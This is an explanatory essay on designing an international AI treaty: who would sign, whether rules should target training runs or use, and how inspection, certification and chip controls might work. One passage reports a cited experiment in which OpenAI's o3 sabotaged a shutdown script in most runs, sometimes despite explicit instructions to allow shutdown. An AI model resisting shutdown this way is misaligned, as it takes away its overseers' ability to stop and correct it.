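# Who would sign an AI treaty, and who would be inspected, when millions of people use generative AI for purposes nobody can foresee

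## Why is it hard to say whom an AI treaty would cover?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A government normally signs first and gives its final consent later, often after a vote in parliament. Once it has consented and the treaty is in force, the state is a party. A state that has only signed is a signatory, and it may have few obligations to the others. Companies and individuals do not join treaties of this kind. A treaty affects them through the laws their government passes to carry it out, which lawyers call national implementation.

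Treaties on dangerous technology often provide for verification, in which the parties gather and judge evidence on whether each of them is keeping the rules. One method is inspection, in which officials go to a site to look around, count things and take samples. States also watch one another from outside, for example with satellites.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is about as simple a case as history offers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 after nine years of on-and-off talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's model treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. START bound only two governments and let each keep 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The missiles and bombers were large, and each military knew where its own were, so an inspector could visit a base and compare what was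 there with what the other side had declared. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that also proposes an AI treaty, uses START to explain that governments go to this trouble because they don't want to take their rivals at their word.

Nuclear inspection also works with many more parties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states go without nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit power plants and research reactors to check that no nuclear material goes into a weapons programme. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that these visits are worthwhile because a bomb needs particular materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials have signatures that instruments can measure, so a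 tiny trace can expose a secret programme.

### From the chip factory to the user

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, pictures or sound in answer to a request. Making it starts with chips, whose supply depends on very few companies. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands.

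The chips go into data centres, large buildings full of computers that supply computing power, or compute. Perhaps a few dozen companies worldwide own sites big enough to train a leading model, and such sites are hard to hide. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate data centres have pushed employment in the related part of American construction 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022.

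In a training run, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through these chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until its answers are good. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A smaller group of developers builds the most advanced models.

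A training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model, and copying the file, unlike copying a missile, costs almost nothing. A developer that keeps its weights private shares them with a few hosting partners at most. If it publishes them, as the makers of open-weight models do, the holders include anyone who has downloaded a copy.

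Most people use generative AI by sending requests to a provider, and never handle the model's weights themselves. A provider is a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers and returns the answers. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Some providers are very large companies, and others are small firms that rent a few machines to run somebody else's open-weight model. There are probably hundreds of providers, at least.

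End users are far more numerous, even at a single provider. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By the end of September, it counted 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A Chinese news report on the same event, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), adds that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products.

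Surveys show how widely AI is used in the United States. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that in November 2025 half of adults used generative AI outside work and 41% of workers used it on the job, up from 36% and 33% fifteen months earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share of businesses using AI of any kind stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg reports 25.0% of workplaces for December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%.

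In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", so the older and newer answers aren't comparable. A treaty that put duties on "users of AI" would also have to define use, but it would have to keep its definition for decades, while a statistical office can change its wording and add a footnote. Firms also underestimated their own adoption, which is 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier. If firms can't reliably predict whether they will use AI, treaty drafters have little hope of listing what firms will use it for.

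### Who consents, what the rule attaches to, who is checked

It was easy to say whom START covered, because the same two governments consented to the treaty, owned the missiles and bombers it limited, and ran the bases its inspectors visited. Nobody needed to ask separately who had to consent, what the limits applied to, and who would be inspected.

With AI, who has consented to a treaty, what it regulates and who gets inspected are separate questions. Suppose a student in Kenya puts a question to an American company's model, and the computer producing the reply is in Ireland. Kenya, the United States and Ireland might all be parties to the treaty, or only one of them might be. The rule might apply to the chips in Ireland, the training run that produced the model, or the student's question. An inspector might go to the data centre or the company's offices, and in principle might want to see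 the student's laptop.

Existing proposals separate who signs from what is regulated and who is inspected, though they seldom discuss the distinction. In the draft from If Anyone Builds It, the parties are "the States concluding this Treaty", as in any arms treaty, but the duties apply to training runs. Under *Article IV*, each party "and entities within its jurisdiction" could carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Above that size a new international agency would have a say, and a run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP would need a special exemption, approved by two-thirds of the agency's executive council. Inspection would therefore fall on whoever operates the computers, usually a company. The treaty would require nothing of a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

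States would also sign a treaty against AI-written propaganda, but it would restrict how people use models, so somebody would have to find out who was using them to write propaganda.

### A legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein

Arguments against any AI treaty with inspections usually start by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero list several differences that make it harder to say whom an AI treaty would cover, though they grant that both technologies could cause a catastrophe, have peaceful uses and emerged amid great-power rivalry. Private companies lead the field in AI, so the states that would sign are mostly not the ones building the models. AI is also decentralised, often openly available and getting much cheaper, so there are many people an inspector might want to check, and their number is growing.

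The difference between AI and nuclear technology that most complicates a treaty is that AI is general-purpose. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States pursues energy deals on roughly those terms with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero find no comparable "mode" of AI that separates a peaceful system from a harmful one. The model that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve poison. Klyman and Piliero draw the nuclear line somewhat too sharply, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian reactors and a centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Still, an inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but has no such way to measure the purpose of a computer program.

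Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the same point more forcefully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They imagine one model writing a legal brief in the morning, drafting a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) at noon and helping to design a protein in the evening, all "with no inspectable change in inventory". A footnote discloses that an AI model largely wrote the part of the article containing this passage, though that does not weaken the argument.

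Inspectors can detect a breach when it leaves evidence that honest conduct does not, such as an extra missile or a trace of plutonium. But a lawyer and a fraudster can use the same AI model on the same chips, so counting machines would not reveal which use was taking place. Their requests do differ, and a provider may keep a record of them, but inspecting those records would mean reading what more than a billion people write. Even that may not be enough. Klyman and Piliero mention a tool that helps businesses write mass emails and could just as easily produce disinformation. Whether a given batch is advertising or deceit can depend on who sends it and what they know to be false. This suggests that a ban on harmful uses would either be impossible to check or require surveillance on a scale that no arms treaty has attempted.

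### Making a model and using one

These objections concern what people do with a finished model, and they apply much less to a rule on how models are trained. A large training run needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity in one building, and a country can count the chips and meter the electricity. Several of the critics concede this. Afina and Lewis, who call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because so many people use it, accept that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. Klyman and Piliero write that compute is one aspect of AI that governments can control, because only a few countries make chips powerful enough to train advanced models.

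A rule on production would also reduce the number of parties covered from a billion people to perhaps a few dozen companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a rule of this kind, based on a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face strict oversight, with audits of their models, information security and internal governance, while ordinary users would not be covered.

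Dodge and Hochberg do not accept the distinction, holding that hours of chip time and model weights are no more open to inspection than a phishing email. But they also describe the inputs to AI as concentrated in Western and allied hands, and they want export controls on all of them, including rented computing and "the chips already in the wild". Enforcing those controls would require knowing where the chips are and who is renting them, which is much of what an inspector of training runs would need to know. They could fairly reply that export controls need no cooperation from China, while inspections on Chinese soil would. That is a reason to doubt that China would consent to inspections, but it does not show that a large training run cannot be detected.

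The more serious problem for rules on production is that, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers, AI has no input that governments could keep out of other people's hands as they do with plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, so a FLOP threshold that catches every worrying model this year may miss some later. And a model slightly behind the best may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. Klyman and Piliero add that models one generation behind the leaders are often free to download, and that once a model exists, preventing its spread or misuse is close to impossible. A rule on production therefore has to take effect before the weights get out, and it can do little about models people already have.

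## Can a treaty bind companies and users who never sign it?

A treaty nearly always reaches companies and users through national laws, so it matters first which states have joined. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules on joining. A state usually gives its final consent by ratifying the treaty. Before that, under Article 18, a state that has signed must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even this duty by announcing that it won't join. A state that has joined must carry out the treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 it can't use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so.

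Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the treaty wouldn't cover a training run in Texas, however many other countries joined, and the parties couldn't send an inspector there. They could still regulate what an American company sold on their own territory, so the student in Kenya might find that a service had changed or disappeared.

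### How a duty reaches a person

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Once a state consents to it, Article VII requires the state to prohibit everyone under its jurisdiction, including companies, from doing the same. The state must enforce this through criminal law that also covers its citizens abroad. It then sets up an office to deal with the treaty's organisation in The Hague, and reports to the organisation on the laws it has passed. Rietiker (2014), in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, adds that parties must make sure private firms handling dangerous chemicals train their staff and guard against accidents and abuse. A government can do that by licensing and supervising the firms.

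Suppose a chemist makes nerve gas in a rented laboratory. Police arrest him under a national law, and a national court tries him. If his country never passed such a law, he may go free, and the other parties to the treaty have a complaint against his government. They can raise it in The Hague, restrict the country's rights under the treaty and, in a grave case, take the matter to the United Nations.

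Drafters could try to put duties directly on AI companies, without relying on national law. Baker (2024) considers this approach, which is less common in international law, in *International law and advanced AI* and concludes that states would probably still have to enforce the duties. The International Criminal Court is evidence for his conclusion. Its founding treaty makes individuals answerable for genocide and war crimes, and the court can try them itself, but it has no police and has to wait for a government to arrest them.

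### When a government answers for private conduct

A state is not normally responsible for what a private person does just because that person lives there or is a citizen. The act counts as the state's own if officials directed or controlled it, or if the government later adopted it. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act, but it still found Iran in breach because the authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing to stop the attack. The court found that the militants' conduct became Iran's own once the country's leaders endorsed the occupation.

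The duty Iran broke at the start is one of due diligence, which requires a government to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm. A government that takes those steps has met the duty even if the harm still occurs. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the same court held that due diligence requires a government to both adopt rules and enforce them with some vigilance against private operators.

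The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, the United States wanted to allow private companies, and Article VI was the compromise. Companies may operate in space, but states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" there, including private ones, and must give companies "authorization and continuing supervision". Many lawyers take this to mean that a company's breach counts as the state's breach, even if the government was careful.

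Governments carry out this duty largely through licences. In 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it was concerned that they would be too small to track. The company had not signed the treaty, but it needed a licence from the American government, which had, and it later paid $900,000 to settle the commission's case.

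Strict responsibility is tolerable in space because there are only a few hundred orbital launches a year, and nobody launches a rocket unnoticed. Large training runs are similar enough that a state might agree to answer for each one it licensed, but it is unlikely to agree to answer for every user. If somebody in Ohio ran a phishing campaign with an open-weight model on a home computer, a rule like Article VI would put the United States in breach even if no official could have known. A due diligence rule would require only that the government have sensible laws against phishing and make a reasonable effort to enforce them. States would probably not accept more than that for end users.

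### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

The United States once prosecuted an ordinary person under the national law that implements an arms treaty, and the case went to the Supreme Court twice. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her best friend's child. She stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and went on Amazon to order potassium dichromate, a chemical commonly used in printing photographs. She spread both chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob. Either can kill in a large enough dose, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to cause a rash. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

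The local authorities did not pursue the matter, but postal inspectors used surveillance cameras at the friend's home to catch Bond, according to ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* (2014). Federal prosecutors then charged her under Section 229, part of the statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

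Congress had copied the treaty's definition into Section 229 almost word for word. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, and counts it as a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a peaceful purpose or one of a few other permitted purposes. Bond's purpose was not peaceful, but her lawyers argued that the statute still did not cover her, and that if it did, Congress had intruded on the American states' power to deal with local crime. The government relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 Supreme Court decision. Justice Holmes wrote in it that if a treaty is valid, the statute that carries it out is indisputably valid too, the New York Times reported.

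In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed Bond to raise the constitutional argument, which a lower court had refused to hear. On 2 June 2014 all nine justices ruled in her favour, though they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a federal law to take over ordinary local crime, and that Section 229 contained no such statement. He reasoned that nobody would call Bond's powders a chemical weapon in everyday speech. Preventing chemical warfare, he wrote, did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard", and on the government's reading a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be committing a serious federal offence.

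Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional for that reason. Scalia accused the majority of finding a clear text ambiguous because they disliked its consequences. He had a point about the text. Rietiker, a specialist in arms control law, also thinks Bond's conduct fell within the convention's definition, which applies in peacetime as much as in war.

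The majority interpreted the American statute and did not decide what the treaty covered. A court in another country, applying a differently worded law under the same treaty, could have upheld the conviction. How far a treaty reaches into private life therefore depends a good deal on national legislators and judges. It also depends on prosecutors. Rietiker argues that the United States would not have broken the treaty by not prosecuting Bond, since the treaty doesn't oblige a party to prosecute every minor case.

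A law against "harmful uses of AI", copied from a treaty, would cause the same problem. It would cover both a gang that uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners and a teenager who uses one to write a cruel anonymous letter. Congress could avoid this by naming the conduct and the people it meant to cover. The justices left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack, but Congress could probably regulate companies that sell AI services across state lines under its existing power over commerce. Countries without a federal system wouldn't face the question of whether a treaty can expand the national legislature's powers in this way.

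The evidence against Bond came from a criminal investigation at one address, after someone had been harmed, and no treaty inspector helped catch her. Rietiker regrets that the court didn't ask whether the authorities had done enough to stop her stealing the compound from her employer. That may be the more useful question for a treaty, because a government can oversee a few chemical companies far more easily than everyone who might want to hurt someone.

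### Inspectors at a private door

Inspection is more intrusive than criminal law in one respect, because inspectors want to enter before anybody has evidence of an offence. Many constitutions restrict such entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let in a federal safety inspector, and the US Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The inspector did not need to suspect the owner of anything, because a judge can grant an administrative warrant if the agency chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. American courts do not require a warrant for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing. The European Court of Human Rights extended the protection of the home to a lawyer's office in 1992.

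These limits could put a state in breach of a treaty, because under the Vienna Convention its own law is no excuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes some allowance for them. When one party demands a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, the second must give as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but an inspection that another country has demanded on suspicion requires a criminal warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that evidence of an offence is there.

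A warrant for a large data centre looks feasible under these rules. A government could publish a neutral inspection plan, or make consent to inspection a condition of the operator's licence. Home users have no such licence, so a government couldn't get their consent this way. The Supreme Court has allowed administrative warrants for housing inspections, but those were for officials checking wiring and plumbing, and searching somebody's laptop for signs of forbidden AI use is much closer to a criminal investigation. An inspector would normally need evidence against that person, which rules out routine checks on users in the United States and probably in most democracies.

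### What Europe's AI convention asks of companies

The first binding international treaty on AI lets governments choose how to deal with companies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from what other private actors do with AI, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence.

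The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a notice from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

Three signatories have so far declared how they will deal with private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union, which can join some treaties in its own right, will use its AI Act of 2024 to apply the principles and obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The Act's duties for users apply to a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, but not to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes such as planning a holiday.

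Signing has gone much faster than ratifying. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded the parliament's consent. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force about three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

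Under the convention, each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to the others on what it has done, first within two years and then periodically. There would be no international inspections, even once the convention is in force. If an American company ignored the principles, the other parties could question the United States about it at a conference, but only if the United States had ratified the convention.

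### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify "jurisdictions", meaning states together with their laws and regulators. Outside auditors would judge how well each government controls its companies. The organization would not certify companies or AI projects, or deal with users. The scheme would not cover military AI.

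To earn a certificate, a state might have to license AI models, the companies that develop them, and large data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the data, hardware and training method. It would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The scheme comes closest to regulating end users by requiring data centres to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

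Certified states would give the certificate its value by restricting trade with uncertified places. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from those places, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Under most treaties, some state has to find the political will to punish a violator, and every state would rather leave that to another. Under this rule, each member's law would already require the punishment, and states would have to agree among themselves not to impose it.

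Certification also protects commercial and military secrets. A government with leading AI companies would be reluctant to let international inspectors examine their algorithms, because the inspectors might pass on what they learned. Under certification, its own regulator oversees the companies, and the international auditors examine the regulator. Small states without such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

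The most obvious way for a government to cheat is to pass the required law and not enforce it. It may want its companies to get ahead, or it may be too weak to enforce the law. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they try to apply existing laws to technology companies. A certificate based only on a country's written laws would be worth very little.

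Aviation has had the same problem for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has the right laws and rules, issues licences properly and gets safety problems fixed. The agency publishes the results but can't punish anyone, so punishment is left to the countries that airlines want to fly to. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a government does not oversee its airlines to the international standard, the FAA can keep those airlines out of the American market. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Auditors of money-laundering controls go further and grade countries on eleven outcomes, so a country whose laws are good but don't work in practice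 gets a poor grade.

These audits fairly answer the objection that nobody would notice a sham regulator, but they give less assurance that the penalty could be enforced. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but an AI service arrives over the internet. A customs officer also cannot tell from a shirt or a car part which model helped to design it, so an import ban would depend heavily on what companies declared about their suppliers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to cover it.

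It also matters which country fails the audit. The United States could downgrade Mexico with little harm to itself. If the auditors refused a certificate to the United States or China, the other members would have to cut themselves off from one of the world's two largest AI industries, and many would probably look for a way out of the agreement. Trager and colleagues expect that if even a few key markets left, others could follow, and that the remaining members might be left with a weaker agreement in which trade restrictions were voluntary.

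## Which governments and companies would have to sign?

A treaty applies to companies through national law, so governments would have to sign first. How many governments depends on what the treaty restricts. A ban on AI-written fraud would need almost every country to sign, since a fraudster can work from anywhere with an internet connection. A limit on training the most advanced models would need far fewer, because few countries have the computers to train them.

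### Where the computers are and who owns them

The world's AI chips are equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit of computing power. The total has more than tripled every year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China nearer 11%, but it measures the electric power of chips that Chinese organisations own rather than the performance of clusters located in China. Neither figure includes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American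 chips through cloud services.

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, the most advanced ones, according to a chart the writer Dror Poleg maintains using Epoch's data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make the best open-weight ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

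Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list because they mostly rent their compute, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of Stanford's figure for the world total. An inspector wanting to see the machines that train an OpenAI model might therefore have to ask Microsoft or Oracle.

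Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have a say because of their role in chip production. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes much of the high-speed memory. If these three stayed outside a treaty, they could keep supplying whoever it was meant to restrain. Including Taiwan would be difficult because the United Nations doesn't recognise it as a state, and China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that did. Diplomats have worked around this problem before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement that also includes the United States.

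A limit on training would start to matter once the United States and China signed it. It would be hard to maintain for long without help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can write a treaty faster than 190 can, and they can amend it more easily when the technology changes. A treaty can still work if a few countries don't sign. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere among themselves. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Radioactive fallout still dropped sharply, because the countries that had done most of the above-ground testing had stopped.

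Countries outside a deal between the United States and China may have more weight in AI. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's compute, Europe about 5%, and all other countries except the United States about 11%. The countries left out would then together own slightly more than China, and a deal that would hold for a couple of years today might not hold as long.

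For now the American president doesn't want an AI treaty. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump described AI as a race with no "second place", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do much with China, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A country that expects to win has little reason to accept limits on its AI development. The United States might reconsider if its lead shrank, or if an accident frightened both countries.

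### If only one side keeps its word

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States would be foolish to sign even if China offered. They argue that American courts and regulators would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. China is also behind in models and chips, so a slowdown that held only in the West would help it catch up. They read China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to write such rules itself. As precedents, they cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles while the other powers knew and did nothing, and the Soviet Union, whose record of compliance they call extremely poor.

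They want the United States to use its control over chips instead of a treaty. It would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the hardware, rented computing, software and skilled people needed for advanced AI, and build its own systems as fast as possible. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg call the policy unilateral, but it would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and so would depend on "focused pressure on U.S. allies". They also admit that restricted chips get past the existing controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Dodge and Hochberg reasonably conclude that governments should enforce the controls more strictly, but an advocate of a treaty could make the same argument about a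 treaty.

A bigger gap is that chip controls do nothing about a danger from American models. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on whether models would let people switch them off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They write that AI is developing "a mind of its own", or something close to it. If they are right, a longer American lead won't protect Americans from systems that American companies build.

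Countries that distrusted each other have accepted limits before, when they feared the same thing and could see what the other side was doing. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union later built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the agreement. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviet Union gained little from the breach, though Dodge and Hochberg could fairly count it as cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years while it was a party to the treaty.

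Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other can suspend or end it. In 2019 the United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The damage from cheating therefore depends on how long it goes unnoticed. A radar takes years to build and doesn't win a war by itself, so a slow response was tolerable. But if China is about six months behind in AI, a secret training programme that ran for a year could put it ahead. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is thus strong against a treaty with slow or feeble checks, but much weaker against one that would expose a large training run within weeks.

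### A coalition that rewards members and squeezes outsiders

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement starts with the United States and China and then adds as many countries as possible. These two would be the first members of the executive council that runs it, and other states with power or special leverage over AI could join the council later. Countries that sign would accept limits on training and checks on their chips, and in return they might get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

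Countries that stayed out of the treaty would face growing pressure. Members would first refuse to sell them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would work to stop smuggling. If one of these countries still tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and then with other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

Most of these measures don't need the outsider's consent, since any government may decline to sell chips or grant visas. But the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The United States and China could veto a condemnation of their own coalition, though a veto wouldn't make an attack lawful.

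The first step, at least, looks enforceable, because customs officers would be looking for crates of chips, whereas Trager and colleagues' scheme would have them look for traces of foreign AI in finished goods. China's membership would also make the controls much tighter, because with both superpowers in the treaty, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy chips in quantity. If China stayed out, a country that couldn't buy from Nvidia might try Huawei, which already supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI.

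The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that such a coalition could survive some holdouts. France and China, both nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, took the benefits and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Most other countries still kept to the treaty. India's case is more worrying for Scher and colleagues. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control their sales, and for decades India had trouble buying reactors and fuel. In 2008 the group exempted India, largely because the United States wanted it as a partner. A rich country that has plenty of energy and wants data centres could hope for the same treatment over AI.

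Offering benefits to members carries a risk. Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, under which countries received nuclear technology and training for civilian purposes. Some of that knowledge ended up in weapons programmes. AI allows a safer bargain, because a member could use a model over the internet without getting the weights or the chips. If the member broke the rules, the provider could cut off access the same day, whereas nuclear training can't be taken back. But members would depend on American or Chinese companies for something their hospitals and ministries used every day, and some governments would rather build their own models.

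Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Every country at once

Some governments would rather include every country from the start. On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the hard limits to later agreements. Turkey's president made a similar appeal. Balakrishnan thought it too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

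Nearly every country joined the climate convention of 1992, the usual model for this approach. But when its members agreed on binding emissions cuts at Kyoto in 1997, the cuts didn't bind the two biggest emitters. China was exempt as a developing country, and the United States signed the agreement but never ratified it.

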